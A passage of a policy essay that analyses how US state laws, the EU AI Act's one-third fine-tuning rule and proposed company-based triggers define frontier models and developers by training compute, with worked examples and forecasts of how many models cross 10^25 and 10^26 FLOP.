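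New York's RAISE Act uses California's categories of developer. The law firm DWT's guide, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), says that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers. This list doesn't mention fine-tuning, but the guide advises companies to check whether their own training exceeds, or will exceed, 10^26 operations, which fits the narrower reading.

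New York is also better placed to settle the matter. DWT notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act, while California's law gives no agency such broad power. The law firm O'Melveny explains that California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. Curl would like the department to count a model's cumulative compute while limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. That would require an amendment, and it would replace a question about compute with one about what counts as a substantial AI business. Cursor would presumably be covered, but a bank with a large AI research group would be hard to classify.

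### The EU's one-third rule

A recital in the AI Act states that firms may modify general-purpose models "into new models". Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't address who is responsible for the result or how large the modification must be. The European Commission tries to fill this gap in its guidelines. A firm that modifies someone else's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

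One third of the compute used to train A's model is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. B used 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the original training compute, so B is not a provider. A remains the provider of the model it released.

B may not know A's total. If B can't reasonably be expected to know it and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure:

- If the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
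- For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These fallback figures are usually much lower than the true limit. If B had used 5 × 10^24 FLOP and had been unable to learn or estimate A's total, it would have counted as a provider, even though it had used only an eighth of the true limit. For an original model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true limit is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the fallback is about 90 times lower.

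Modifiers therefore benefit from knowing the original compute, but the Act doesn't guarantee them that information. The European Commission lists computational resources among the details providers must document for the authorities. Its list of what providers must give downstream firms covers tasks, technical specifications, integration and training data, but not compute. Providers of open models without systemic risk may be exempt from both kinds of documentation.

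### Why the Commission chose a share of the original compute

The European Commission expects a model modified with this much compute to differ significantly from the original. The authorities and other firms may need to know about the change. So much training also probably involved a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission thinks its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would alter that risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications.

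The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 10 billion weights and 6 × 10^23 for one with 100 billion. Under a fixed limit, a firm modifying the larger model would reach the limit after training on fewer tokens.

The number of weights cancels out of the comparison, so a firm that trains all of them reaches the limit when it uses a third as many tokens as the original developer. The limit therefore varies with the amount of text the original developer used, regardless of the model's size. Among the Commission's reference models, a modifier could train the one with 3.8 billion weights on up to 1.1 trillion more tokens without becoming a provider. For the one with 600 million weights, whose developer used far more text, the limit is 12 trillion. The difference is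 defensible if extra text changes a heavily trained model less, but the Commission doesn't make that argument.

For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute used to update weights, which also affects the ratio of modification compute to original compute. Suppose a firm modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and another 6 × 10^23 to train on it. The weight updates amount to 20% of the original compute, which is below the limit. If data generation also counted, the modification would amount to 40% and the firm would be a provider.

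In 2025 the European Commission thought that few modifications would reach a third of the original model's training compute, and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Composer 2.5 is apparently well beyond that threshold, since Cursor's additional training took several times as much compute as the base. Cursor would be the provider of that model in the EU if Composer is general enough to count as a general-purpose model. That seems likely, because Composer started from a general model and the final guidelines treat code as a kind of text. The Commission had suggested in its April 2025 draft that a model trained only on code might be too narrow, but it dropped that example from the final version.

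A modifier that becomes a provider has lighter documentation duties than a firm that builds a model from scratch. According to the European Commission, it needs to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The law firm DLA Piper adds that the new provider must comply immediately, without the extra time allowed for older models.

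### Small modifications with large effects

Lawyers object that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. DLA Piper reports having seen institutions rapidly and materially change the capabilities of open models by fine-tuning them with modest data sets and far less than a third of the original compute. This evidence is anecdotal, since the firm gives no names or measurements, but it is consistent with the large gains that o1 made over GPT-4o.

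The objection is stronger for risk than for capability. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point to emergent misalignment, in which a little fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in ways its developer didn't expect. They also describe an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. The original provider may not know about this, and the organisation has used too little compute to become a provider itself, so no one would have to evaluate the changed model for systemic risk.

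One proposal would keep the one-third compute limit but add a "consequence scan", a structured check for major risks that a modification may have introduced. A firm that modifies a model would become a provider if it exceeded the limit or if the scan found a major risk. The scan would also cover changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's documents.

The combined test would deal with the hate-speech case, but it could also make many ordinary firms providers. In one of the proposal's examples, a model fine-tuned on news reports falsely accuses someone of a crime, and the modifier becomes a provider because the risk was foreseeable from the data. A newspaper that fine-tuned a model on its own archive might also become a provider. Limiting the scan to the most serious risks would be consistent with the Commission's aim of sparing most modifiers.

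The guidelines already leave some room for such cases. The legal test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third limit is only an indicator of that. In principle, the Commission could treat a firm as a provider after a much smaller but dangerous modification. However, the Commission tells firms in its FAQ that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm below the limit would have good reason to rely on that.

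### SB 1047's fixed line and its derivatives

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more compute than that would have been responsible for a new covered model. Otherwise, the result would have remained a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's safety duties would have extended to it.

At a price of around $100 million for 10^26 operations, A's model would have cost about $120 million and met the bill's cost test as well as its compute test. B's version would have been a derivative, since 10^24 is only a thirtieth of the fine-tuning line. The same facts give these results under each rule:

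| Rule | Compute B can add before duties begin | B after adding 10^24 | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, counting B's own compute | 10^26 | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| SB 53, on Curl's reading | None | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| EU guidelines | 4 × 10^25 | Not a provider | Provider with systemic-risk duties |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 | Has made a derivative | Developer, with duties that extend to the derivative |

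B has no duties in three of the four rows, but the rules differ on who is responsible for B's changes. SB 1047 made A responsible for limiting the risks from derivatives, including changes to an open model that A could not see or stop. Under the EU rules, A remains responsible for the risks it can reasonably foresee. Under SB 53, if only B's own compute counts, A reports on the model it released and nobody has to report on B's version, even if B has removed the safeguards.

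SB 1047's line of 3 × 10^25 was always stricter than a one-third rule would have been, because every covered base model was above 10^26, and a third of 10^26 is about 3.3 × 10^25. The difference is small for a base model just over the threshold. For a base model of 10^27, the bill's line would have been 3% of the original compute, while a third would be 3.3 × 10^26. A modifier could then use three times the American threshold of 10^26 and still not be a provider in the EU.

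### How two firms can cross the European threshold without either being covered

The one-third rule also leaves a gap around the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission gives no example, so the figures here are calculated independently from its rules. Suppose A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and B, acting independently, adds 2 × 10^24, less than a third as much. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 would trigger the Act's presumption of systemic risk if one firm had done all the training.

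A is the provider of a model below the threshold. B's compute is 22% of the original model's, so B is not a provider. A is not responsible for B's version under the lifecycle rule, because B acted independently. The modified model was therefore trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but has no provider to notify the Commission or assess its risks. The Commission could still argue that B had made a significant change, but B would be well within the published limit.

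With one modifier, this can happen whenever the original model was trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, adding a third of the original compute doesn't bring the total to 10^25. B has no provider duties if it adds exactly 3 × 10^24 FLOP to A's model. If it adds even slightly more, it becomes a provider, and the guidelines' rule on reused weights adds A's compute to the total, which puts the model above 10^25 FLOP and gives B the full systemic-risk duties.

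A chain of modifiers can go much further. In the next example, each firm adds just under a third of the compute in the model it receives:

| Firm | Compute added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| A (original developer) | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| B | 3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| C | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| D | 5.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| E | 7.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |

Together, the four modifiers have used more than twice as much compute as A, but none of them has crossed the limit. At the price used earlier, B's share would cost about $3 million and E's about $7 million, which many companies could afford. If the chain continued, the ninth modifier would take the total past 10^26. If only each firm's own compute counts, California would still have no frontier developer to regulate, since even the ninth would have added only about 3 × 10^25.

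These figures assume that "the original model" means the one each firm received. The guidelines don't make this clear. If it means the first model in the chain, the limit is 3 × 10^24 for everyone, and D and E would be well over it. But firms that stayed within that lower limit could still reach 2.1 × 10^25 together, because the rule doesn't add one modifier's compute to another's.

Long chains of this kind are unlikely to arise by accident while most fine-tuning uses so little compute. A more realistic concern is a single modifier pushing a model from just below 10^25 to above it. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's April 2025 draft addressed this by also making a modifier a provider if the combined compute of the original model and the modification crossed 10^25 for the first time. They approved of this rule as a way to stop firms from dividing development among themselves,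 but the final guidelines don't include it.

Restoring that rule would make B responsible in both the first example and the chain, because B crosses the threshold. C, D and E would still not be responsible, because the model they received was already above it. The rule would also be harsh on a firm that added a trivial amount of compute to a model at 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps without knowing how close it was to the threshold. Requiring a minimum contribution would prevent this. Counting all modifications since the last firm with a provider's duties, instead of each one separately, would cover the rest of the chain, but every firm would then need records from the ones before it.

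The gap may not exist at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. If A's model was trained with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, it is probably not a general-purpose model, and the one-third rule covers modifications of general-purpose models. A firm that creates a general-purpose model by adding 2 × 10^22 FLOP could be its provider under the ordinary definition, because it developed that model. The guidelines don't discuss this case.

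### Splitting the work on purpose

A developer might try to exploit these gaps by giving part of the training to another firm. The EU's main protection against this is the phrase "on behalf of". The European Commission treats a company as the provider if it has a model developed for it and places that model on the market. The lifecycle rule also covers later training by a contractor. If A hires B to add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to its model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, A is the provider of a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

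It is harder to tell whether one firm is acting on another's behalf when both benefit. Suppose B pays A to pre-train a base model to B's specification and then fine-tunes it. B has had the model developed, so it should be responsible for the total compute from both stages. If A trains the same model on its own initiative and B buys a licence afterwards, B is a modifier. A purchase agreed halfway through pre-training falls between these cases. The contract and evidence of who chose the design and paid for the training will help show whether A was acting for B.

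Fine-tuning services raise a similar problem, because the customer supplies the data while the original provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and considers control over the weights an important factor. If the provider counts as the modifier, each customer's version is another branch of the provider's own model. It then matters, for services with thousands of customers, that the guidelines are unclear about whether to add up the compute used for each branch.

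When a consortium develops a model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though in some cases the provider may be the consortium itself. Either way, one body is responsible for the whole model. This suits a project such as FlexOlmo, where separate organisations can train expert modules for one network. It works less well if organisations release compatible modules independently and an outsider combines them, because there is no coordinator and the outsider may do almost no training.

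A developer can also shift responsibility by clearly excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another firm then builds the model into a product sold there, that firm becomes the model's provider, even if its own changes fall below the one-third limit. A European company that adds 10^23 FLOP to an excluded model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sells a chatbot based on it could therefore have the systemic-risk duties for the entire model.

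California's law has no equivalent of "on behalf of". It defines affiliates as companies under common control, but CounselStack's text uses the term only in the revenue test for large developers. The definition of a frontier developer refers only to "a person". Suppose one subsidiary of a group pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25. The group has trained a frontier model, but neither subsidiary has used enough compute alone. A court might infer that the legislature deliberately left affiliates out of the compute test, since it included them in the revenue test a few lines later.

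The state could answer that the parent company used all the compute through its subsidiaries, which is convincing if the parent planned and paid for both stages. It would be simpler to amend the definition to count the compute a person has used "together with its affiliates". That would stop a group from dividing a run among its own companies, and it would not make Airbnb responsible for Alibaba's training.

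Affiliation doesn't cover independent companies that cooperate. Casper and colleagues propose treating formal partners as one developer, so two companies with a joint development agreement would add their compute together. In the American example, 7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations would add up to 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. However, the proposal wouldn't cover companies that cooperate without a formal relationship. For example, one company could publish its model's weights knowing that another planned to continue the training.

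Their proposal to count a developer's own recent open releases would apply to base models as well as teacher models. It would stop a company from publishing a base model, downloading it the next day and counting only the later training. The enacted laws already count both stages when the same company does them, so this safeguard matters mainly if legislators adopt the proposed exemption for other open models. The company could still wait out the six-month limit, but a developer of frontier models would then be building on a base that its competitors had also had for half a year.

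## Which developers each reading covers

How much the choice of unit matters depends on how a company organises its training. Four invented developers cover most of the possibilities at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP:

- *Developer A* trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and makes three variants from it, using another 2 × 10^25 on each.
- *Developer B* trains a large, a medium and a small model in separate runs from random weights, with 5, 4 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and sells all three under one name.
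- *Developer C* trains one model in a single run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.
- *Developer D* has fifteen unrelated projects, each with its own name and its own run of 10^25 FLOP.

| Developer | Single run | Lineage | Model family | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 10^25: no | 8 × 10^25: no | 1.2 × 10^26: yes | 1.2 × 10^26: yes |
| B | 5 × 10^25: no | 5 × 10^25: no | 1.2 × 10^26: yes | 1.2 × 10^26: yes |
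| C | 1.1 × 10^26: yes | 1.1 × 10^26: yes | 1.1 × 10^26: yes | 1.1 × 10^26: yes |
| D | 10^25: no | 10^25: no | 10^25: no | 1.5 × 10^26: yes |

The American laws support the reading in the lineage column, so C is the only frontier developer of the four in California and New York. In Europe, A, B and C are covered on any reading, because each has at least one run above 10^25 FLOP. D isn't covered there, because its projects equal the threshold but don't exceed it.

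Developer A is the hardest case under California's wording. All three rounds of variant training are fine-tuning of a preceding foundation model, so a regulator could add their compute to the base model's and reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations. But the lineage reading is better, because the total has to belong to a model that "was trained using" that much compute, and none of A's models was trained using more than 8 × 10^25.

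The order of A's work also matters. If A had trained the second variant from the first and the third from the second, it would have used the same amount of compute, but the third variant would have a total of 1.2 × 10^26 and A would be a frontier developer. Training the variants in parallel keeps A under the threshold as long as it never merges them. This is only a modest loophole, because three specialized models are probably less useful than one model that has had all the training.

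B's result in the family column depends on defining a family by brand name. If a family means models with a shared base, B has three families of one model each and is under the threshold.

### Forecasts and what they count

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the line was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The projection works in three steps:

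1. Estimate the largest training run of each year from spending on hardware, performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, this grows 4.6-fold a year.
2. Spread the other models out below the largest run, following the pattern from 2010 to 2024, with an adjustment for how many models are likely to be close to the largest.
3. Estimate how many notable models developers will publish each year, draw that many from the distribution, and count those above the threshold.

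The forecasts are very uncertain. For the start of 2027, the conservative scenario gives about 10 models above 10^26 and the aggressive one about 80. For 2030, they give 61 and 528. Epoch AI tested a simplified version of the method on past data. With data up to 2022, its forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5.

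All these figures depend on what Epoch AI treats as a distinct model. It counts models that involve a new training run above the threshold, and doesn't count post-trained variants separately. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Epoch AI chose this rule partly because variants are numerous and hard to track, but it acknowledges that some may be significant in their own right.

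Read literally, the rule also applies the threshold to the training run alone. The count would then leave out a model that passes 10^26 operations only when its pre-training and post-training are added together, even though it is a frontier model under California law.

Epoch AI warned that its definition might be narrower than those in some policy frameworks, and gave the EU's draft one-third test as an example. Because the final guidelines dropped that test for a provider's own modifications, Epoch AI's way of grouping variants is now quite close to the lifecycle rule. The main difference is how the EU treats heavy modifications by other firms.

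Applying three ways of counting to the four invented developers shows how far the definition can move a tally. The figures assume that A releases its three variants but not the base:

| What counts as one model | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Each new pre-training run, as Epoch AI counts | 5 | 1 |
| Each released set of weights, with its lineage | 7 | 1 |
| Each brand-name family | 3 | 3 |

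Grouping models by family reduces the count at the lower threshold, because models that were already above it are counted as one. It increases the count at the higher threshold, because models that were individually below it exceed it when their compute is combined.

Epoch AI's count includes only notable models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or the best at some task. In 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. The restriction excludes few models near the frontier, since very large models tend to be expensive enough to be notable. But as the frontier moves up, 10^25 and then 10^26 FLOP will become ordinary amounts of compute, and a count of notable models will miss more of the models a regulator would have to handle.

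Kumar and Manning (2025) published the other detailed forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a month earlier. They projected the total compute that developers would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes. They expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They took their data on existing models from Epoch AI and left out downstream modifications, so their forecast also doesn't cover firms that build on someone else's model.

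The two forecasts roughly agree. Epoch AI's median forecast is over 80 models above 10^26 at the start of 2028 and over 200 by the start of 2030. This implies about 140 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both use the same dataset and nearly the same definition of a model.

### Comparing the forecasts with known models

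When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, about 30 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. To match Epoch AI's median projection, developers would have needed to release about eight more above 10^26 by the end of that year and another 20 during 2026.

It is hard to tell from public information whether they did. In April 2026, the press reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, which is consistent with the forecasts but isn't a count. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the large labs generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so most entries in any recent count would be estimates by outsiders.

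Those estimates now look too high for at least one leading company. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. He was expanding on Kaplan's disclosure, published the same day, that most Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Some of the models at or below that level advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

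A comment by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about compute on the forum LessWrong, shows how much this can change a count. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he wrote in a reply to backslashN that if the true figure were a quarter of that, or about 7.5 × 10^25, Opus 4.5 to 4.8 would probably all be below 10^26. In that case, a tally that used the old estimate and counted each release would have had four models too many, while one that grouped the releases by shared pre-training might have had only one too many.

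This is also a problem for the forecasts, which don't explicitly model algorithmic progress because Epoch AI lacked evidence about how it would affect spending. If developers can now advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, the number of models above that line could fall below the projection even if AI progress doesn't slow. But companies may use the savings to train even larger models, and one company's figures are weak evidence about the others.

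### What Anthropic's figure includes

backslashN reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training, but doesn't report whether it also includes compute for generating synthetic data, running a teacher model, or training that a release inherits from an earlier one. Inherited training could be the largest of these. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may be an existing model that Anthropic pre-trained further with help from Mythos 5, a more powerful one. If the figure for each release covered only the new training, some legal totals would be higher than the disclosure implies. Nothing indicates that Anthropic counted this way, but a reader can't rule it out.

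Nesov also raises the question of numerical precision. Chips can do 8-bit operations considerably faster than 16-bit ones, so a developer that trains in 8 bits gets more operations from the same hardware. The disclosure doesn't specify whether it counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations. This makes no difference under SB 53, which counts all "integer or floating-point operations" alike.

The meaning of "most of the Claude models" depends on what counts as one model. Suppose a company makes seven releases in a year. Five share one base and have totals below the 10^26 threshold, and the other two come from separate, larger runs above it. Most of the releases are below the threshold, but two of the three pre-training runs are above it. Anthropic appears to be counting releases, which is a natural way to describe a product range but gives more weight to models that it updates often.

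### One model above the line

The word "most" implies that at least one Claude model used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models, did, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos's training took around 10^27 FLOP. These are outsiders' guesses, and similar guesses were too high for Opus, but Mythos would still be above the threshold if Greenblatt's figure were five times too high.

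Training one such model makes a developer a frontier developer. The definition, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. A company that exceeded the compute threshold once in 2025 and has stayed below it since is still a frontier developer. If it also meets the revenue test, it is a large frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

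But becoming a frontier developer doesn't bring the company's other models under the law. Take a large developer with one model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and five independently trained models at 6 × 10^25 each:

- *Transparency reports.* The developer must publish one for the large model. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* lists the contents, which include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also give the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. All of these items concern "the frontier model", and the five smaller models need no report.
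- *Incident reports.* The developer must report critical safety incidents only for the large model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a public-safety authority, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).
- *Internal use.* The periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use also cover only the large model.

SB 53 probably applies to a company in Anthropic's position but requires no transparency report for most of the models the company released in 2026, though it can still publish one. The law would require nothing of a rival whose models were all just below 10^26 operations, even if those models were equally capable.

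McCandlish similarly argued, according to IT之家, that a threshold of 10^26 alone may miss capable models, and said that relying on it had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most companies' because it believes its training is more efficient. That makes the recommendation more credible than it would be from a company that expected the change to affect mainly its competitors.

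The disclosure is also relevant to California's review of its definitions, in which the California Department of Technology must assess whether "frontier model" still applies to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Models that pushed the frontier with less than 10^26 operations are evidence that the current definition leaves out some such models. The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before the disclosure, but it must consider recent developments, so it could still take the figure into account.

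### Firms for which the unit decides the outcome

The choice of unit can change whether a developer is over the line only if its largest run is at or below the threshold and everything it trains adds up to more. If *r* is the developer's total training compute divided by its largest run, that happens when the largest run is between

10^26 / r and 10^26

For A, r is 2, so the unit matters if the base run took between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The range starts at about 4.2 × 10^25 for B, where r is 2.4, and at about 6.7 × 10^24 for D, where r is 15. Epoch AI projects that training all the world's notable models in a year will take about five times as much compute as the largest single run. A company that does the largest run should therefore have a fairly low r, at least before counting unpublished experiments.

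The choice of reading most affects efficient developers that make many products from one base model just under the compute threshold. If their revenue is above $500 million, they have no duties under the lineage reading but all of them under the family reading. Anthropic would be an example if it didn't also have larger models. Companies that train several mid-sized models separately are in a similar position if the law defines a family by its name. A large technology group with separate teams working on video, speech and robotics looks more like D, and only a developer-wide count would cover it.

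None of the four columns settles whether firms that build on other companies' base models are covered, because the law must first specify whose compute to include.

The unit doesn't matter for C, or for any developer with at least one run above 10^26, which includes xAI if the estimate for Grok-3 is right. It also doesn't matter for a developer if all of its training adds up to less than the threshold, which must be true of nearly all universities and small companies.

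Lowering the American threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would cover A, B and C on any reading. Disputes about what counts as one model or run would then concern developers whose largest run is a little below 10^25. The lower threshold would cover many more models at first. On Kumar and Manning's figures, 15 times as many models were above 10^25 as above 10^26 in April 2025, but the ratio should fall to a little over two to one by the end of 2028, because so many models will be above both.

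David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP could impose costs on smaller developers and so favour the best-funded labs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use around 10^27, a hundred times as much. The gap is smaller for the Claude models that Anthropic now places below 10^26, some of which were at the frontier. The cost to a small developer also depends on the rest of the law. If a law with the lower threshold kept California's revenue test for the heavier duties, a company with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a full risk framework. If the lower threshold applied only to large developers, the company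 would have no new duties.

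## Triggers that do not depend on what one model is

The definition of a model matters less if a law attaches duties to the company that trains the models, or if a regulator can correct the result of a compute count. These approaches replace the question of what one model is with other boundary questions, such as what counts as research spending or how capable a model must be, and only some of those are easier to answer.

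### Revenue as an additional test

California and New York also have a revenue test, but it applies only to developers that meet the compute test, so coverage still depends on what counts as one model. A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with $40 billion in revenue has no duties under either law if each of its models used 9 × 10^25 operations.

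Companies already measure their revenue, and outsiders can read the accounts of a listed company. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a group from escaping the revenue test by keeping its sales in one subsidiary and its training in another. In New York, the test also affects who faces civil penalties, because the New York State Senate's text provides them only for violations by large frontier developers. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. Once a company has one frontier model and enough revenue, these duties don't depend on how many models it has.

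The test works badly for companies that train large models before they sell anything. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company without revenue that people believe is doing large training runs. The test also takes effect after a delay, so a company with revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 becomes a large developer only at the start of 2028.

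An earlier version of SB 53 was closer to a company-based law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

### Spending tests in New York and Michigan

The first versions of New York's RAISE Act used spending instead of revenue. An early State Senate print combined the $100 million total described earlier with a minimum of $5 million spent on at least one frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) noted that the spending test could cover different companies from California's revenue test.

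The spending test counted only spending on frontier models, so it was less of a company-wide test than it appears. A developer could spend $90 million on each of ten models below 10^26 operations, or $900 million altogether, and its total under the test would be zero. A developer with one non-distilled frontier model met the test automatically, because such a model cost more than $100 million by definition. The total therefore mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled from someone else's.

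JD Supra reports that the act kept the test when it was first signed. The later amendment replaced the test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) depends much less on what counts as one model. It defines a large developer as one that has developed a foundation model with at least $5 million of compute and, within the past 12 months, one or more foundation models with at least $100 million of compute in total. Developers value the compute at cloud prices from the time they used it. The bill has no threshold in computing operations.

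The four invented developers from the previous section show the difference. The dollar figures assume that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million and that each developer did all its training within a year:

| Developer | Training compute | Cost | California, by lineage | Michigan bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one base, three variants | 1.2 × 10^26 | $120 million | No | Yes |
| B: three separate sizes | 1.2 × 10^26 | $120 million | No | Yes |
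| C: one large run | 1.1 × 10^26 | $110 million | Yes | Yes |
| D: fifteen unrelated projects | 1.5 × 10^26 | $150 million | No | Yes, if enough are foundation models |

A's total is above $100 million whether the regulator counts the shared base once or once per variant. D's status depends on what its projects are. If six are narrow models for weather or speech, the other nine cost only $90 million and D is not covered.

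A developer that finishes a $45 million model every seven months also stays below the $100 million threshold, because it never has more than $90 million of models in any 12-month period. If cloud prices halved, a developer could do twice as much training before reaching $100 million. This lets the amount of training needed to trigger coverage rise with the industry, but a model covered one year might not be covered if a developer trained it again later.

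The bill's reporting duties also do not depend on when a model counts as new. A large developer would have to publish a report at least every 90 days. For each type of critical risk, the developer would assess whichever of its models posed the highest level of that risk, released or not. This requirement is stronger than the industry proposal to report only on the best variant.

Michigan has not enacted the bill. A committee reported it favourably in September 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills*. The last action listed in LegiList's *HB 4668* is the bill's referral to another committee on 19 March 2026.

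### Regulating companies by research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose making the company the main trigger for regulation. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and suggest that a law could count spending on compute alone.

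Part of their argument is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly used too little training compute for California's vetoed SB 1047 to have covered it. Reasoning models also perform better when they run for longer on an answer, which adds nothing to their training compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the counting rules to become unmanageable. In their hardest case, automated research, a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the second model inherits the first one's status even though the two share no weights, and whether a third model would inherit it if the second discovered the third's design. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept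 that such questions have answers, but they expect states to choose different ones and developers to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

Other risks don't come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a capable agent and the other is weaker but contains more information about biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. American law often regulates banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after shipping it, so approving each drug separately makes more sense.

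Under their approach, a covered company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. Between those disclosures, it might also have to disclose major decisions likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a serious risk. These duties would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new system. This would end most disputes about versions and families, although "substantial" gains would need a definition, as "substantially modified" versions do in California.

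### Objections to a company-based trigger

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking. They add that evasion would be obvious because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheap models behind the frontier, whose developers spend far less than $1 billion. They think the largest companies would still need separate rules in that case, but admit they don't have a very good answer for everyone else.

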